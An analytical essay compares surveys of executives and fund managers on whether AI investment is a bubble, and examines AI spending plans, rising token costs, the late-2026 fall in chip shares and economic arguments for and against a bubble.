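The survey most similar to KPMG's *2026 CEO Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) is Stagwell's *Priorities and Perspectives of American CEOs* (2025). Three months before KPMG's survey, Stagwell, a marketing group, asked 100 chief executives of companies with at least 10,000 employees to choose between two statements. Fifteen percent chose "An AI bubble is forming, and it poses a risk", and 85% chose "AI is in a growth phase, no concern". The ten-point difference from KPMG's result could be due to chance, because the samples were small.

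Neither statement suits a chief executive who sees a bubble but expects it to do little harm. Some people with that view may have chosen the second statement, which doesn't mention a bubble. In its press release, Stagwell (2025) nevertheless described the 85% as seeing a healthy growth phase "rather than a bubble".

KPMG's two separate percentages leave open whether the same people see a bubble and keep investing. Stagwell's results are better evidence on this question. Of its chief executives, 86% planned to increase investment in AI, 14% planned to maintain it and none planned to cut it, so everyone who saw a bubble forming planned to invest at least as much as before. Only about 15 people were in that group.

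Wording also affected the two surveys' results on whether AI is overhyped. Stagwell made respondents choose between "AI is overhyped", which 5% chose, and "AI will be transformative", which 95% chose. In KPMG's survey, 77% agreed with a single statement that generative AI may have been overhyped but that its long-term impact was likely to be underhyped.

Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute got a higher figure at its June 2025 summit, which more than 150 chief executives attended. Of those polled, 60% did not believe that AI hype had led to overinvestment, and the other 40% raised concerns, the organisers wrote in Fortune (2025). The question was about money already spent and did not use the word "bubble". The audience also included venture capitalists and technology founders, who probably know more about the AI builders' spending than chief executives in industries such as retail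 do.

### Accenture's 10% and 51%

Accenture's surveys give the clearest case of wording changing the result. *Pulse of Change* (2026), published in July, reported that 10% of 3,000 senior executives believed "a significant bubble exists". In the next edition, Accenture (2026) reported that 32% saw "signs of an AI bubble, down from 51% in July". The 10% and the 51% therefore seem to come from the same edition.

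Both can be true if Accenture offered a scale, for example "no signs", "some signs" and "a significant bubble". If the 51% includes everyone at the top of the scale, 41% saw signs of a bubble but not a significant one. KPMG's question may have had no middle option, so we don't know how many of that 41% would have agreed that there was an AI investment bubble.

Human Resources Director left out the word "significant" when it reported that 10% believed "such a bubble exists", which makes it sound as if the other 90% saw none. Outsourcing Today's *Accenture Study* reported that only 7% in Europe believed the market was experiencing an AI bubble. That is close to the worldwide 10%, so it may have omitted the same word.

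The fall from 51% to 32% in about three months is too large to be due to chance with 3,000 respondents in each round. But Accenture also changed the sample between rounds, lowering the minimum company revenue from $500 million to $300 million and adding a country to the previous 20. Executives had not become more optimistic in general, since the share who expected their domestic revenue to grow over the next twelve months fell from 90% in January to 71%.

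### Fund managers

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month. It asks about an AI bubble in several ways, and the answers are easy to confuse.

In October 2026 about 45% of the managers surveyed expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026). This is the closest of the bank's recent results to KPMG's question, but it concerns the following year, so a manager who thought a bubble already existed and would burst before January could have answered no.

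In November, 34% of fund managers surveyed picked an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. News reports often quote this figure, but EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) rightly points out that it does not establish that a bubble exists. It also doesn't show how many managers believe in one, because a manager could think a bubble improbable and still consider it the worst danger, or be sure there is one and fear inflation more.

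Because each manager picks only one risk, the figure also moves when other fears grow or fade. Between April and June it rose from 5% to 28%, according to 卜 (Bu), in *高处不胜寒？*, while the share picking geopolitical conflict fell from 44% to 12%. The bubble's share rose again from 23% in October to 34% in November, while the share most worried about a disorderly rise in bond yields fell to 13% from more than 30%, by the figures in Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). Many managers may have held the same view of AI throughout and only become less worried about something else. The second most common choice in November was the cloud companies' ability to service their growing debts, so the 34% leaves out some managers who were also worried about AI spending.

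Bank of America's question about investment is more useful here. In November a record net 38% said that companies were investing too much, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). "Net" means the share who said too much minus the share who said too little, so the share who saw overinvestment was between 38%, if nobody said too little, and 69%, if everyone else did. The question covered companies in general, but the managers were clearly thinking about AI. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reported that in the same survey, 52% expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more.

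The table lists the main results in order of date. Words in quotation marks are the sponsor's own, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Sponsor | Date of answers | Who answered | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | June 2025 | Chief executives at a summit of more than 150 | Has AI hype led to overinvestment? | 60% no, 40% raised concerns |
| Stagwell | 21 October to 10 November 2025 | 100 US chief executives | "An AI bubble is forming, and it poses a risk" | 15% |
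| KPMG | 26 January to 17 February 2026 | 100 US chief executives | There is "an AI investment bubble", and they have adapted or see no effect on their commitment | 25% |
| Accenture | April to June 2026 | 3,000 senior executives in 20 countries | "A significant bubble exists" | 10% |
| Accenture | April to June 2026 | The same 3,000 | See "signs of an AI bubble" | 51% |
| Accenture | July to August 2026 | 3,000 senior executives in 21 countries | See "signs of an AI bubble" | 32% |
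| Deloitte | 24 August to 8 September 2026 | 200 North American finance chiefs | Are US shares overvalued? | 83% yes |
| Bank of America | 2 to 8 October 2026 | 161 fund managers | Will there be an AI bubble in 2027? | 45% yes, 42% no |
| Bank of America | 6 to 12 November 2026 | 169 fund managers | What is the biggest tail risk? | 34% an AI bubble |
| Bank of America | 6 to 12 November 2026 | The same 169 | Are companies investing too much? | Net 38% yes |

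### Share prices and spending

The highest figure in the table, 83%, is the share of finance chiefs in Deloitte's third-quarter survey who called US shares overvalued, up from 49% in the second quarter, as Estrada reported. Over roughly the same months, the share of executives in Accenture's survey who saw signs of an AI bubble fell by 19 points. The samples differ, and Deloitte asked about all US shares, but the opposite movements suggest that executives asked about an "AI bubble" were not thinking only of the stock market.

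Deloitte's survey also found that 90% of finance chiefs were more optimistic about their own company's financial prospects. KPMG's chief executives were likewise more confident in their own companies than in the economy. Asking whether the market is overpriced will therefore turn up many more sceptics than asking executives about their own plans, even among the same people.

Ed Hardy, who leads Deloitte's US financial services business, gave Estrada a reason why high share prices might increase spending on AI. When a company's shares look expensive, buying them back is a poor use of its cash, so finance chiefs look for a better one, and Hardy connects that search with rising investment in AI. Suppose a manufacturer has $100 million to spare and would normally buy back its own shares. If it thinks they are worth $40 but they trade at $60, it would pay $100 million for shares worth $67 million.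 An AI project that returns $90 million would lose less. If this is common, a bubble in share prices could lead companies to spend on AI projects they would otherwise have rejected, although the manufacturer could also keep the cash.

### Whether investors see a bubble more often

Investors probably saw a bubble more often than executives by the autumn of 2026, but the evidence is weak because no sponsor asked both groups the same question. One comparison supports this: 45% of fund managers expected an AI bubble in 2027, while 32% of executives surveyed by Accenture a month or two earlier saw signs of one. But a few months before that, 51% of the executives saw signs, which is higher than the fund managers' figure.

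Of the chief executives Yale surveyed, 40% raised concerns about overinvestment, close to the fund managers' net 38%. But the fund managers answered seventeen months later, in a falling market, and more executives might have raised concerns by then too.

Executives may have been more sceptical of share prices than investors were. In June 2026, 56% of fund managers said AI shares were in a "boom", while 21% said they had reached "euphoria", the stage of extreme valuations. 9% thought share prices fully reflected AI's benefits. In Deloitte's second-quarter survey, 49% of finance chiefs thought US shares were overvalued. Fund managers who own a lot of technology shares have some reason to think the price is fair, since they have more at stake than a finance chief at an industrial company.

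There is still good reason to expect investors to worry more than chief executives about the builders' spending. Fund managers own the builders' shares and bonds, so they lose money directly if a data centre never earns back its cost. Most of the chief executives only buy AI, and a glut of data centres might even make it cheaper for them. Stagwell asked the chief executives in its survey how AI's effect on market sentiment, including fears of a bubble, would affect their company's forecast for 2026, and 59% expected no effect. The rest were almost evenly split between expecting a positive effect and a negative one.

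Executives may also understand the phrase "AI bubble" differently from fund managers. Kahn (2025), in *AI bubble talk grips the market. The C-suite?*, described a conference in Riyadh where executives accepted that some AI companies might be overvalued, but almost all expected AI to change their own business. Kahn describes the fear of an AI bubble as the concern that AI might be "a flash in the pan". For someone who understands it that way, agreeing that there is a bubble means doubting that the technology works. A fund manager is more likely to take the phrase to be about prices, and can agree that there is a bubble while expecting AI to transform the economy.

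Fund managers answer every month and can sell within minutes, so their opinions can follow the market closely. The November survey took place during a slump in chip shares, which fell 27% between early October and 16 November, four days after the survey closed. The chief executives in KPMG's survey had answered nine months earlier, and most of them were in the middle of projects that they could not sell.

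### How firm the spending plans were

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives, and published the results in January 2026. BCG reported that 94% of the chief executives said they would continue investing in AI at current or higher levels even if the investments did not pay off "in the next year". Wilkins left out the words "in the next year", which wrongly implies that the chief executives would keep investing even if AI never paid off.

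A year is a short time to wait for a return on AI projects, since most American chief executives in KPMG's 2025 Outlook expected to wait at least that long. About 90% of the chief executives BCG surveyed believed AI agents would bring measurable returns in 2026, so many of them were promising to be patient about a delay they did not expect.

BCG's other results make the 94% look less firm. It classed about 70% of chief executives as "pragmatists", who invest in AI only when they see clear value and low risk. At least 64% of the chief executives (94 + 70 − 100) must therefore be pragmatists who would keep spending through a year without a payoff. They may see clear value in the longer run or be less cautious than BCG's label suggests. Half of the chief executives also thought they could lose their job if AI did not pay off, which gives them a reason to sound committed.

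Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives of listed companies and found that 68% planned to spend more on AI in 2026. It also surveyed 400 investors, and its *CEO and Investor Confidence Remains Strong Heading Into 2026 Despite Global Headwinds* (2025) puts the combined value of the companies and the investors' portfolios at about $19 trillion. Stagwell ran its survey in almost the same weeks, and its figure of 86% is too far from Teneo's to be due to chance. Stagwell's chief executives were all American and ran companies with at least 10,000 employees. Teneo's came from around the world, and their companies had revenue of $1 billion or more, according to Maruccia's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026*.

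Executives in charge of AI, whose own budgets and careers depend on AI spending, were even keener. Quinn reported that in a survey of senior data and AI executives at 110 large American companies, more than nine in ten said their organisation would raise its AI investment over the next year.

Accenture asked what executives would do if a bubble burst, and support fell sharply:

| Sponsor | Date | Who answered | What they said they would do | Result |
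|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teneo | October to November 2025 | More than 350 chief executives of listed companies | Spend more on AI in 2026 | 68% |
| Stagwell | October to November 2025 | 100 US chief executives | Increase investment in AI | 86% |
| Accenture | November to December 2025 | 3,650 senior executives | Increase AI investment even if a bubble burst | 46% |
| BCG | Published January 2026 | 640 chief executives | Hold or raise AI investment even without a payoff in the next year | 94% |
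| KPMG | January to February 2026 | 100 US chief executives | Put at least 5% of the 2026 capital budget into AI | 79% |
| Accenture | April to June 2026 | 3,000 senior executives | Continue to invest in AI even if a bubble burst | 52% |
| Accenture | July to August 2026 | 3,000 senior executives | Keep increasing AI investment even if a bubble burst | 49% |

The 46% comes from CIO Dive, which also reported that nearly nine in ten of those executives planned to increase AI investment in the coming year. CIO&Leader reported that 60% in India would keep increasing AI investment if the bubble burst. The three worldwide figures do not show a trend, because a company that cut its AI budget from $40 million to $10 million would still "continue to invest" but would not "keep increasing" its investment.

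In Accenture's latest round, 75% of executives planned to increase AI investment over the next twelve months, but only 49% would keep increasing it if a bubble burst. At least 26% of all the executives, or about a third of those planning an increase, therefore had plans that depended on a bubble not bursting. This is hard to reconcile with Walsh's claim that chief executives regard AI as a required investment, if that means spending more every year. It fits the idea that many companies were investing because others were, although executives might also expect a burst to cause a recession that would shrink every budget.

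### The $37 billion figure

Wilkins also wrote that the average company in BCG's survey would double its AI spending in 2026, "up from the $37 billion spent on AI in 2025". This can't be right. BCG's release does not contain the figure, and puts planned AI spending for 2026 at about 1.7% of revenue. If that is double the year before, companies spent about 0.85% of revenue in 2025. At that rate, a company spending $37 billion would need the following revenue:

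```
revenue = $37 billion / 0.0085 = about $4,400 billion
```

No company has revenue close to $4.4 trillion. The vast majority of the executives worked at companies with revenue above $500 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026). At 0.85% of revenue, a company with $500 million in revenue would have spent about $4 million on AI in 2025, and one with $5 billion about $43 million.

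Two simple mistakes could have produced the number. The average may have been $37 million, which would imply average revenue of about $4.4 billion, a believable figure for this sample. Or $37 billion may have been the total for all 2,360 companies surveyed. That is about $16 million each, which would imply average revenue of $1.8 billion, also believable. In either case, the average company would have spent roughly a thousandth of what Wilkins reported, or less.

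### Who paid for the surveys

Accenture, BCG and Deloitte sell advice on AI, as KPMG does. One of the actions BCG recommends in its release is to "commit investments at scale". Teneo surveyed its own clients, according to Maruccia. Bank of America's interest is different, since it earns money when investors trade and companies borrow, which can happen with or without a bubble.

Accenture reported the highest share of executives who saw signs of an AI bubble, 51%, although consulting firms would be expected to find few such executives if these interests had distorted the answers. Accenture's interest shows more in which results it featured. On the summary page of its July edition, it reported that "only" 10% saw a significant bubble and left out the 51% who saw signs of one. It included the 51% on the summary page of the next edition, when it could report that the figure had fallen to 32%.

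## What happened to AI shares and company spending after the survey

In KPMG's later surveys, companies planned to spend about as much on AI as they had in early 2026, or slightly more, although many scaled back individual projects because of cost. AI shares fell sharply in October and November, but in early December chip shares were still well above their level at the end of 2025. KPMG had finished collecting answers before shares fell, so its surveys don't show how companies reacted.

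### Planned spending through the third quarter

KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reported that American organisations planned to spend an average of $202 million on AI over the next twelve months, down from $207 million a quarter earlier. The worldwide average was $188 million in the second quarter, according to KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026). It rose to $210 million in the third, according to Sugue's *KPMG survey finds AI shift to governance & security* (2026), published on 2 October.

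| Survey round | US average ($ million) | Worldwide average ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 88 | no worldwide survey |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 130 | no worldwide survey |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 124 | no worldwide survey |
| First quarter of 2026 | 207 | 186 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 202 | 188 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | not in KPMG's online summary | 210 |

The two averages describe different groups. The American survey covers organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, while the worldwide one includes those with as little as $50 million. A company with $50 million in revenue can't spend $188 million on AI, so most of the worldwide average must come from much larger companies. That average also depends on how KPMG weights the answers by size and region.

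The averages are noisy too. The American figure fell from $114 million to $88 million between the first two quarters of 2025, then rose to $130 million. A change from $207 million to $202 million therefore means very little, and some of the 12% worldwide rise between the second and third quarters of 2026 may be noise.

Asset managers and private equity firms were an exception to the general steadiness. The share of their leaders who said AI would remain a top investment priority in a recession fell from 94% in the first quarter to just over half in the second, according to Randall (2026), in *AI spending in asset management tops $100m as agent adoption stalls*. Worldwide, the share of leaders who would keep AI as a top priority rose from 74% to 79% over the same period. Randall took the second-quarter figure for asset managers and private equity firms as a sign of durable commitment, but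 a fall of about 40 points is far too large to be due to chance in samples of 100. KPMG may have changed the question or reached a different mix of firms. If it did neither, these investors lost much of their enthusiasm months before AI shares fell.

A company can spend more on AI while spending less on technology overall. The consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI coding tools. If a company cancels a $5 million software licence and spends $2 million on coding tools instead, its AI spending rises by $2 million while its total technology spending falls by $3 million.

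### Costs above expectations

More than half of businesses faced significantly higher AI costs than they had expected, even though token costs had fallen, according to *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026). A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI developers usually charge businesses by the token.

Bills can rise while prices fall because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots. Suppose an insurer's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day, using 2,000 tokens for each, at $10 per million tokens. The insurer then replaces it with an agent that handles 10,000 claims a day, using 50,000 tokens for each, after the price has dropped to $4:

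```
chatbot:  10,000 ×  2,000 =  20 million tokens × $10 per million = $200 a day
agent:    10,000 × 50,000 = 500 million tokens × $4 per million  = $2,000 a day
```

The price fell by 60%, but the bill is ten times as high. The agent may still be worth it if it saves enough work, but an insurer that budgeted for a falling price would spend far more than it planned.

In the second quarter, 49% of organisations in KPMG's worldwide survey had delayed or scaled back AI agents because the expected costs began to outweigh the value. KPMG denied that this reflected a loss of confidence, and the companies' answers give some support to that. 79% said they would keep AI as a top priority in a recession, so at least 28% (49 + 79 − 100) had delayed or scaled back agents but would still prioritise AI in a recession.

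The 49% figure also suggests that companies were more willing to stop than they had claimed in BCG's January survey, in which only 6% planned to pull back if AI did not pay off. But BCG's question was about AI investment as a whole, and a company can pause one agent and spend the money on another AI project.

Only 26% of companies in the American survey could fully see their AI running costs in real time. In KPMG's separate industry samples, 54% of technology leaders said these costs were fully visible, compared with 31% in banking and 4% in asset management and private equity.

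Slow controls make this worse. Most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their AI use if costs passed approved limits, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026). If a fault made the insurer's agent repeat each step 20 times, the bill would be $40,000 a day, or $200,000 after five days. The insurer normally spends that much in 100 days.

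In KPMG's American survey, 41% of leaders said they would consider "token-maxxing", encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible, often with a leaderboard. Edwige Sacco, who leads workforce innovation at KPMG, warned that this rewards activity over outcomes.

KPMG reported that by the third quarter, 74% of American organisations required a cost review before approving an AI project, up from 61%, and 43% had budgets for tokens or computing, up from 36%. However, Sugue reported that only 12% of organisations worldwide consistently compared the value of AI with its cost across the whole organisation.

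Cost overruns make continued spending weaker evidence of commitment. If a company budgets $20 million for AI and receives bills for $30 million, its spending is 50% above plan even though nobody decided to invest more.

### The October 2026 CEO Outlook

KPMG published its annual CEO Outlook on 15 October. Nearly four in five of the 400 American chief executives surveyed called AI a top investment priority, but only 9% said current AI models had transformed their organisation, according to Marketplace.

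The first figure had changed little in a year. The 2025 results for listed and private companies combine to about 74%. If KPMG asked the same question both times, chance could explain the rise of about five points.

Marketplace asked Walsh why companies kept spending when so few had been transformed. He repeated that changing old processes takes time and added that companies had to clean up their data. A year earlier, companies or their investors might have expected an immediate return. Walsh had not met a chief executive who doubted that the technology would help over time.

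"Transformational" is also a high standard, because a $10 million system that saves an insurer $3 million a year is a good investment even if it doesn't transform the business. In the third-quarter American survey, 58% of organisations reported measurable value from AI and 37% reported stronger financial performance.

The results of KPMG's second-quarter worldwide survey depended heavily on the measure of success. While 76% of leaders said AI was delivering meaningful business value, only 7% placed their organisation in the "established ROI" phase. That was the last of six phases, and leaders could choose only one. The 7% figure probably understates the share of companies earning a return, because a company that was earning one but still spreading AI across its departments might have chosen the fifth phase.

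The worldwide Outlook survey ran from 11 August to 21 September, according to EconoTimes. The American answers almost certainly come from the same six weeks, because KPMG's *CEO Outlook* (2025) included the Americans in the worldwide sample, and the 2026 edition appears to do the same.

The chief executives expressed their commitment to AI before the sharpest falls in AI shares. The survey closed about two weeks before chip shares began to slide and 45 days before the Nasdaq's worst day.

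The nearest KPMG source after that day is a 19 November interview with Walsh. In *Boardroom AI talks turn from job cuts to cyber threats*, Revell (2026) reported that Walsh's conversations with chief executives about AI now centred on business transformation and cyber risks. This is weak evidence that companies were not cutting back, because Walsh was summarising private conversations and KPMG sells help with both subjects.

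### Actual spending

Plans can differ from what companies end up spending. For AI builders, the accounts show that spending in 2025 exceeded the forecasts. The table compares what three of them told investors in January and February 2025 with The Decoder's figures for what they spent that year:

| Company | Forecast for 2025 ($ billion) | Spent in 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 100 | 132 |
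| Alphabet | about 75 | 92 |
| Meta | 60–65 | 71 |

Together they spent almost a quarter more than the total of their forecasts.

Spending by companies that buy AI can't be checked in the same way. A bank's accounts, for example, don't have a line for AI, because the cost is spread across software, cloud services, consultants and wages. US national accounts record investment in software and computer equipment but don't separate out AI.

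The revenue of companies that sell AI gives an indirect check on KPMG's average spending figure of $202 million. OpenAI announced that its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and Anthropic announced a rate of $14 billion in February 2026. If just 1,000 large American companies each spent KPMG's average, they would spend $202 billion a year, about six times the two companies' combined worldwide revenue.

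The gap has probably narrowed, because both companies were growing several-fold a year. Some of it arises because Microsoft, Google and many others also sell AI, and because a buyer's AI budget includes staff and consultants. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that the typical large company spends close to $202 million.

Official statistics are more useful for measuring construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026, the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%. GDP, the value of everything produced in the country in a year, was a little over $30 trillion, so 0.3% is somewhat under $100 billion. That is much less than the $610 billion that four builders had forecast for 2026.

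The main reason is imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on chips and equipment made abroad, only the other $30 million adds to American production. Furman found that most of the money went on imports, although the construction is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

A year earlier, Furman had calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. He did not subtract imports, and he measured a share of growth in a slow half-year. The two results are compatible, but the newer one is a better guide to what the economy would lose if construction stopped.

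Furman estimated the total gain from AI investment and the stock market boom that came with it at about 0.6% of GDP. Higher share prices raise GDP mostly because shareholders feel richer and spend more. About half of the gain depended on share prices, which had already started to fall.

### The fall in AI shares

Chip shares began to slide in early October. *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that they fell for eight trading days in a row, their longest losing streak since 2008. *Chip Stocks' Losing-Streak Claims Diverge as SOXX Slides 11.6%* (Holloway, 2026) noted that reports disagreed about the length of the streak, but that a large fund of chip shares had lost 11.6% in 20 days. It also pointed to worries about the credit of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

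The wider technology market had its largest one-day drop on 5 November. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing and about returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

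The PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies, fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen that much two months in a row. It lost a quarter of its value in total, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026).

The fall was uneven. On 23 November Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, restored Jensen Huang as chief executive. Its shares rose 31% and its market value grew by nearly $1 trillion in a day, according to headlines in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. During trading the next day, Nvidia was down 6% and the chip index 6.2%. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that chip shares had lost most of their gain by the end of that day.

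The chip index climbed back above 10,000 in early December, then fell 6.4% on 4 December (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite closed that day at 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026), slightly below its 5 November close.

Chip shares were still up for the year. The PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index closed at 9,626.80 on 2 December, 35.9% above its level at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). If it lost a quarter of its value in two months, it must have been at about 13,000 at the end of September, more than 80% higher than at the end of 2025.

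The fall therefore does little to vindicate a chief executive who told KPMG in February that AI shares were too expensive. An investor who bought the chip index at the end of 2025 was still up about a third on 4 December, and only those who bought later in the boom had lost money. That chief executive could still be right if prices fall further, or if the companies' profits prove too low to justify even the December prices.

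### Why a fall in prices does not prove a bubble

Even without a bubble, share prices can fall because investors learn something new. If a chip company loses a large customer, its shares should drop, even if the earlier price was reasonable given what investors knew at the time.

Share prices can also fall when expected profits haven't changed. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explain how prices can rise and then fall during a technological revolution even if investors make no mistakes.

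In the model, a new technology starts on a small scale, and nobody knows how productive it will be. Investors learn by watching it, and good news raises the share prices of the companies that use it. A failure at this stage would hurt only a small part of the economy, so investors can limit the risk by owning many other assets and don't demand much extra return for holding the shares.

If the news stays good, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt the technology. Investors can then no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money, because their other shares and their wages also depend on the technology. They therefore demand a higher return for holding its shares, which lowers the price they will pay.

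A small change in the required return has a large effect. Suppose a company will earn $1 per share next year, pays out all its profits, and investors expect profits to grow 4% a year indefinitely. The share is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate:

```
required return 8.0%:  1 / (0.080 − 0.04) = $25.00
required return 9.3%:  1 / (0.093 − 0.04) = $18.87
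```

The price falls by a quarter, about as much as chip shares lost in October and November, even though investors expect the same profits as before.

Pástor and Veronesi also explain why technological revolutions look like bubbles in hindsight. People remember the technologies that spread, and a technology usually spreads only after a run of surprisingly good news, which also pushes up the share prices of companies tied to it. Investors at the time could not have known that the news would be good, or that a fall would follow. The two economists found patterns that fit their model in American railway shares before the Civil War and technology shares around the internet boom.

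The model can be compared with events in 2026, because a higher required return should also push down the shares of companies outside the new industry, though by less. The figures below are the closing levels of four American share indexes, as shown on the pages of 24/7 Wall St., the site that published Ehsan's articles:

| Index | 16 October 2026 | 4 December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 (large companies, many in technology) | 29,213.40 | 26,887.10 | −8.0% |
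| S&P 500 (about 500 large companies) | 7,665.00 | 7,291.60 | −4.9% |
| Dow Jones (30 large companies) | 51,999.60 | 50,751.50 | −2.4% |
| Russell 2000 (about 2,000 smaller companies) | 2,724.81 | 2,771.82 | +1.7% |

Smaller companies' shares rose slightly, which is hard to reconcile with investors demanding a higher return throughout the economy. The rise fits better with bad news specific to the builders, or with a bubble in their shares. But seven weeks is short, and other news may have helped smaller companies.

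The pattern also helps explain why companies that only buy AI might not have changed their plans. Most of them are outside the industry whose shares fell most, so the fall did not necessarily make it harder for them to raise money.

### Spending, debt and share prices

Economists can judge whether there is an investment bubble by comparing what companies spend on AI with what AI earns. The four companies forecast spending $610 billion in 2026. If all of it buys equipment that lasts five years, and the companies want a return of 10% a year, they would need about $161 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take 40% of revenue, they would need about $268 billion in revenue every year for five years to recover their 2026 spending and earn that return.

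At the rates they announced around the start of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $34 billion a year. The comparison is too harsh on the builders, because buildings last much longer than five years, some of Amazon's capital spending goes on warehouses, and the builders also earn money from AI in ways that don't appear as AI revenue, such as better-targeted advertising. But the comparison still shows that AI revenue had to grow many times over for the spending to pay off.

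Debt determines who bears the losses. In the earlier example, a $10 billion data centre brings in only $7 billion. If the owners paid for it with their own money, they lose $3 billion and nobody else is affected. If they borrowed $8 billion, the $7 billion doesn't cover the loan, so the owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose at least $1 billion. The lenders may then cut back on loans to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

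AI builders have been borrowing much more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle issued $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to a January 2026 report by BofA Securities. The largest builders have big profits from other businesses to help repay their debts. A company like CoreWeave, which depends on renting out AI computing, has much less income from other sources, which may be why investors worried about its credit first.

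Investors usually judge share prices by dividing them by annual earnings. Nvidia's 31% rise, worth nearly $1 trillion, implies that the company was worth a little over $4 trillion on 23 November. That was about 35 times the roughly $120 billion it earned in the financial year that ended in January 2026. If its profits have grown since, the ratio to its latest earnings is lower. Cisco, which made internet equipment, traded at more than 100 times its earnings at its peak in 2000.

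Companies that sell AI models are harder to judge. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% during trading on 24 November, leaving the company worth about $1.06 trillion, according to National Business Daily. At that value, an investor who wants a 5% annual return would need Anthropic to earn $53 billion a year indefinitely, or less at first and much more later. Whether that is too much to expect depends almost entirely on forecasts of its growth.

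To value the whole market, economists often divide prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. For the S&P 500, this ratio was about 40 at the start of 2026, close to its record of 44 in 1999. The index was about 6.5% higher on 4 December than at the end of 2025, and average earnings have probably grown too, so the ratio is unlikely to have moved far from 40.

### The case for a bubble and the case against

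The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in October 2025 that, on some measures, American share prices were comparable to those at the peak of the internet bubble. It also said that the five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, more than at any time in 50 years. Disappointing news about AI could therefore hurt anyone with a fund that tracks the index, including people who never chose to invest in AI.

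*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu, gives the best argument from an economist that AI investment is a bubble. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American GDP by only about 1% over ten years, or roughly $300 billion a year by the tenth year. That is about half of what four builders planned to spend in 2026, and most of the gain would go to companies and workers outside the AI industry.

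The estimate now looks outdated, however. Acemoglu assumed that companies would find it profitable to hand over only about 5% of work tasks to AI within ten years, and drew on studies of early chatbots. Tinkoff and colleagues reported that, by August 2026, 31% of respondents from large organisations had told McKinsey they were already scaling up agents that write software. The estimate also leaves out the builders' sales to the rest of the world. It is still a useful reminder that AI has to raise production by a lot before this much spending can pay off.

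The main argument against a bubble is that the largest builders make a lot of money. Peter Oppenheimer, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, argued in October 2025 that technology shares had risen mainly because profits had, whereas speculation about future growth had mostly driven earlier bubbles. Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio of about 35 after its 31% rise suggests this argument was still reasonable a year later, at least for Nvidia, which sells the chips. But Nvidia's profits come from the other builders' spending. If that spending proves excessive, both will fall, and a ratio based on past earnings would not show this in advance.

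Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued the same month that a crash would do less damage to the financial system. His reasons were that AI investment had risen by less than 0.4% of American GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% for the internet boom between 1995 and 2000, and that the companies were mostly not borrowing to pay for it.

Both parts of that argument are weaker now. The four builders forecast that they would spend $250 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. That increase is about 0.8% of American GDP, although some of the money goes to data centres in other countries. The companies are also now raising money by selling bonds.

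I would put more weight on whether AI buyers gain enough to keep paying. In November, Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If that remains true for several years, buyers will have little reason to spend several times as much as they do now, and much of the data centre construction will have been an investment bubble. But the data centres companies ordered in 2026 have barely begun to earn money, and equipment that lasts five years will be in use until about 2031.
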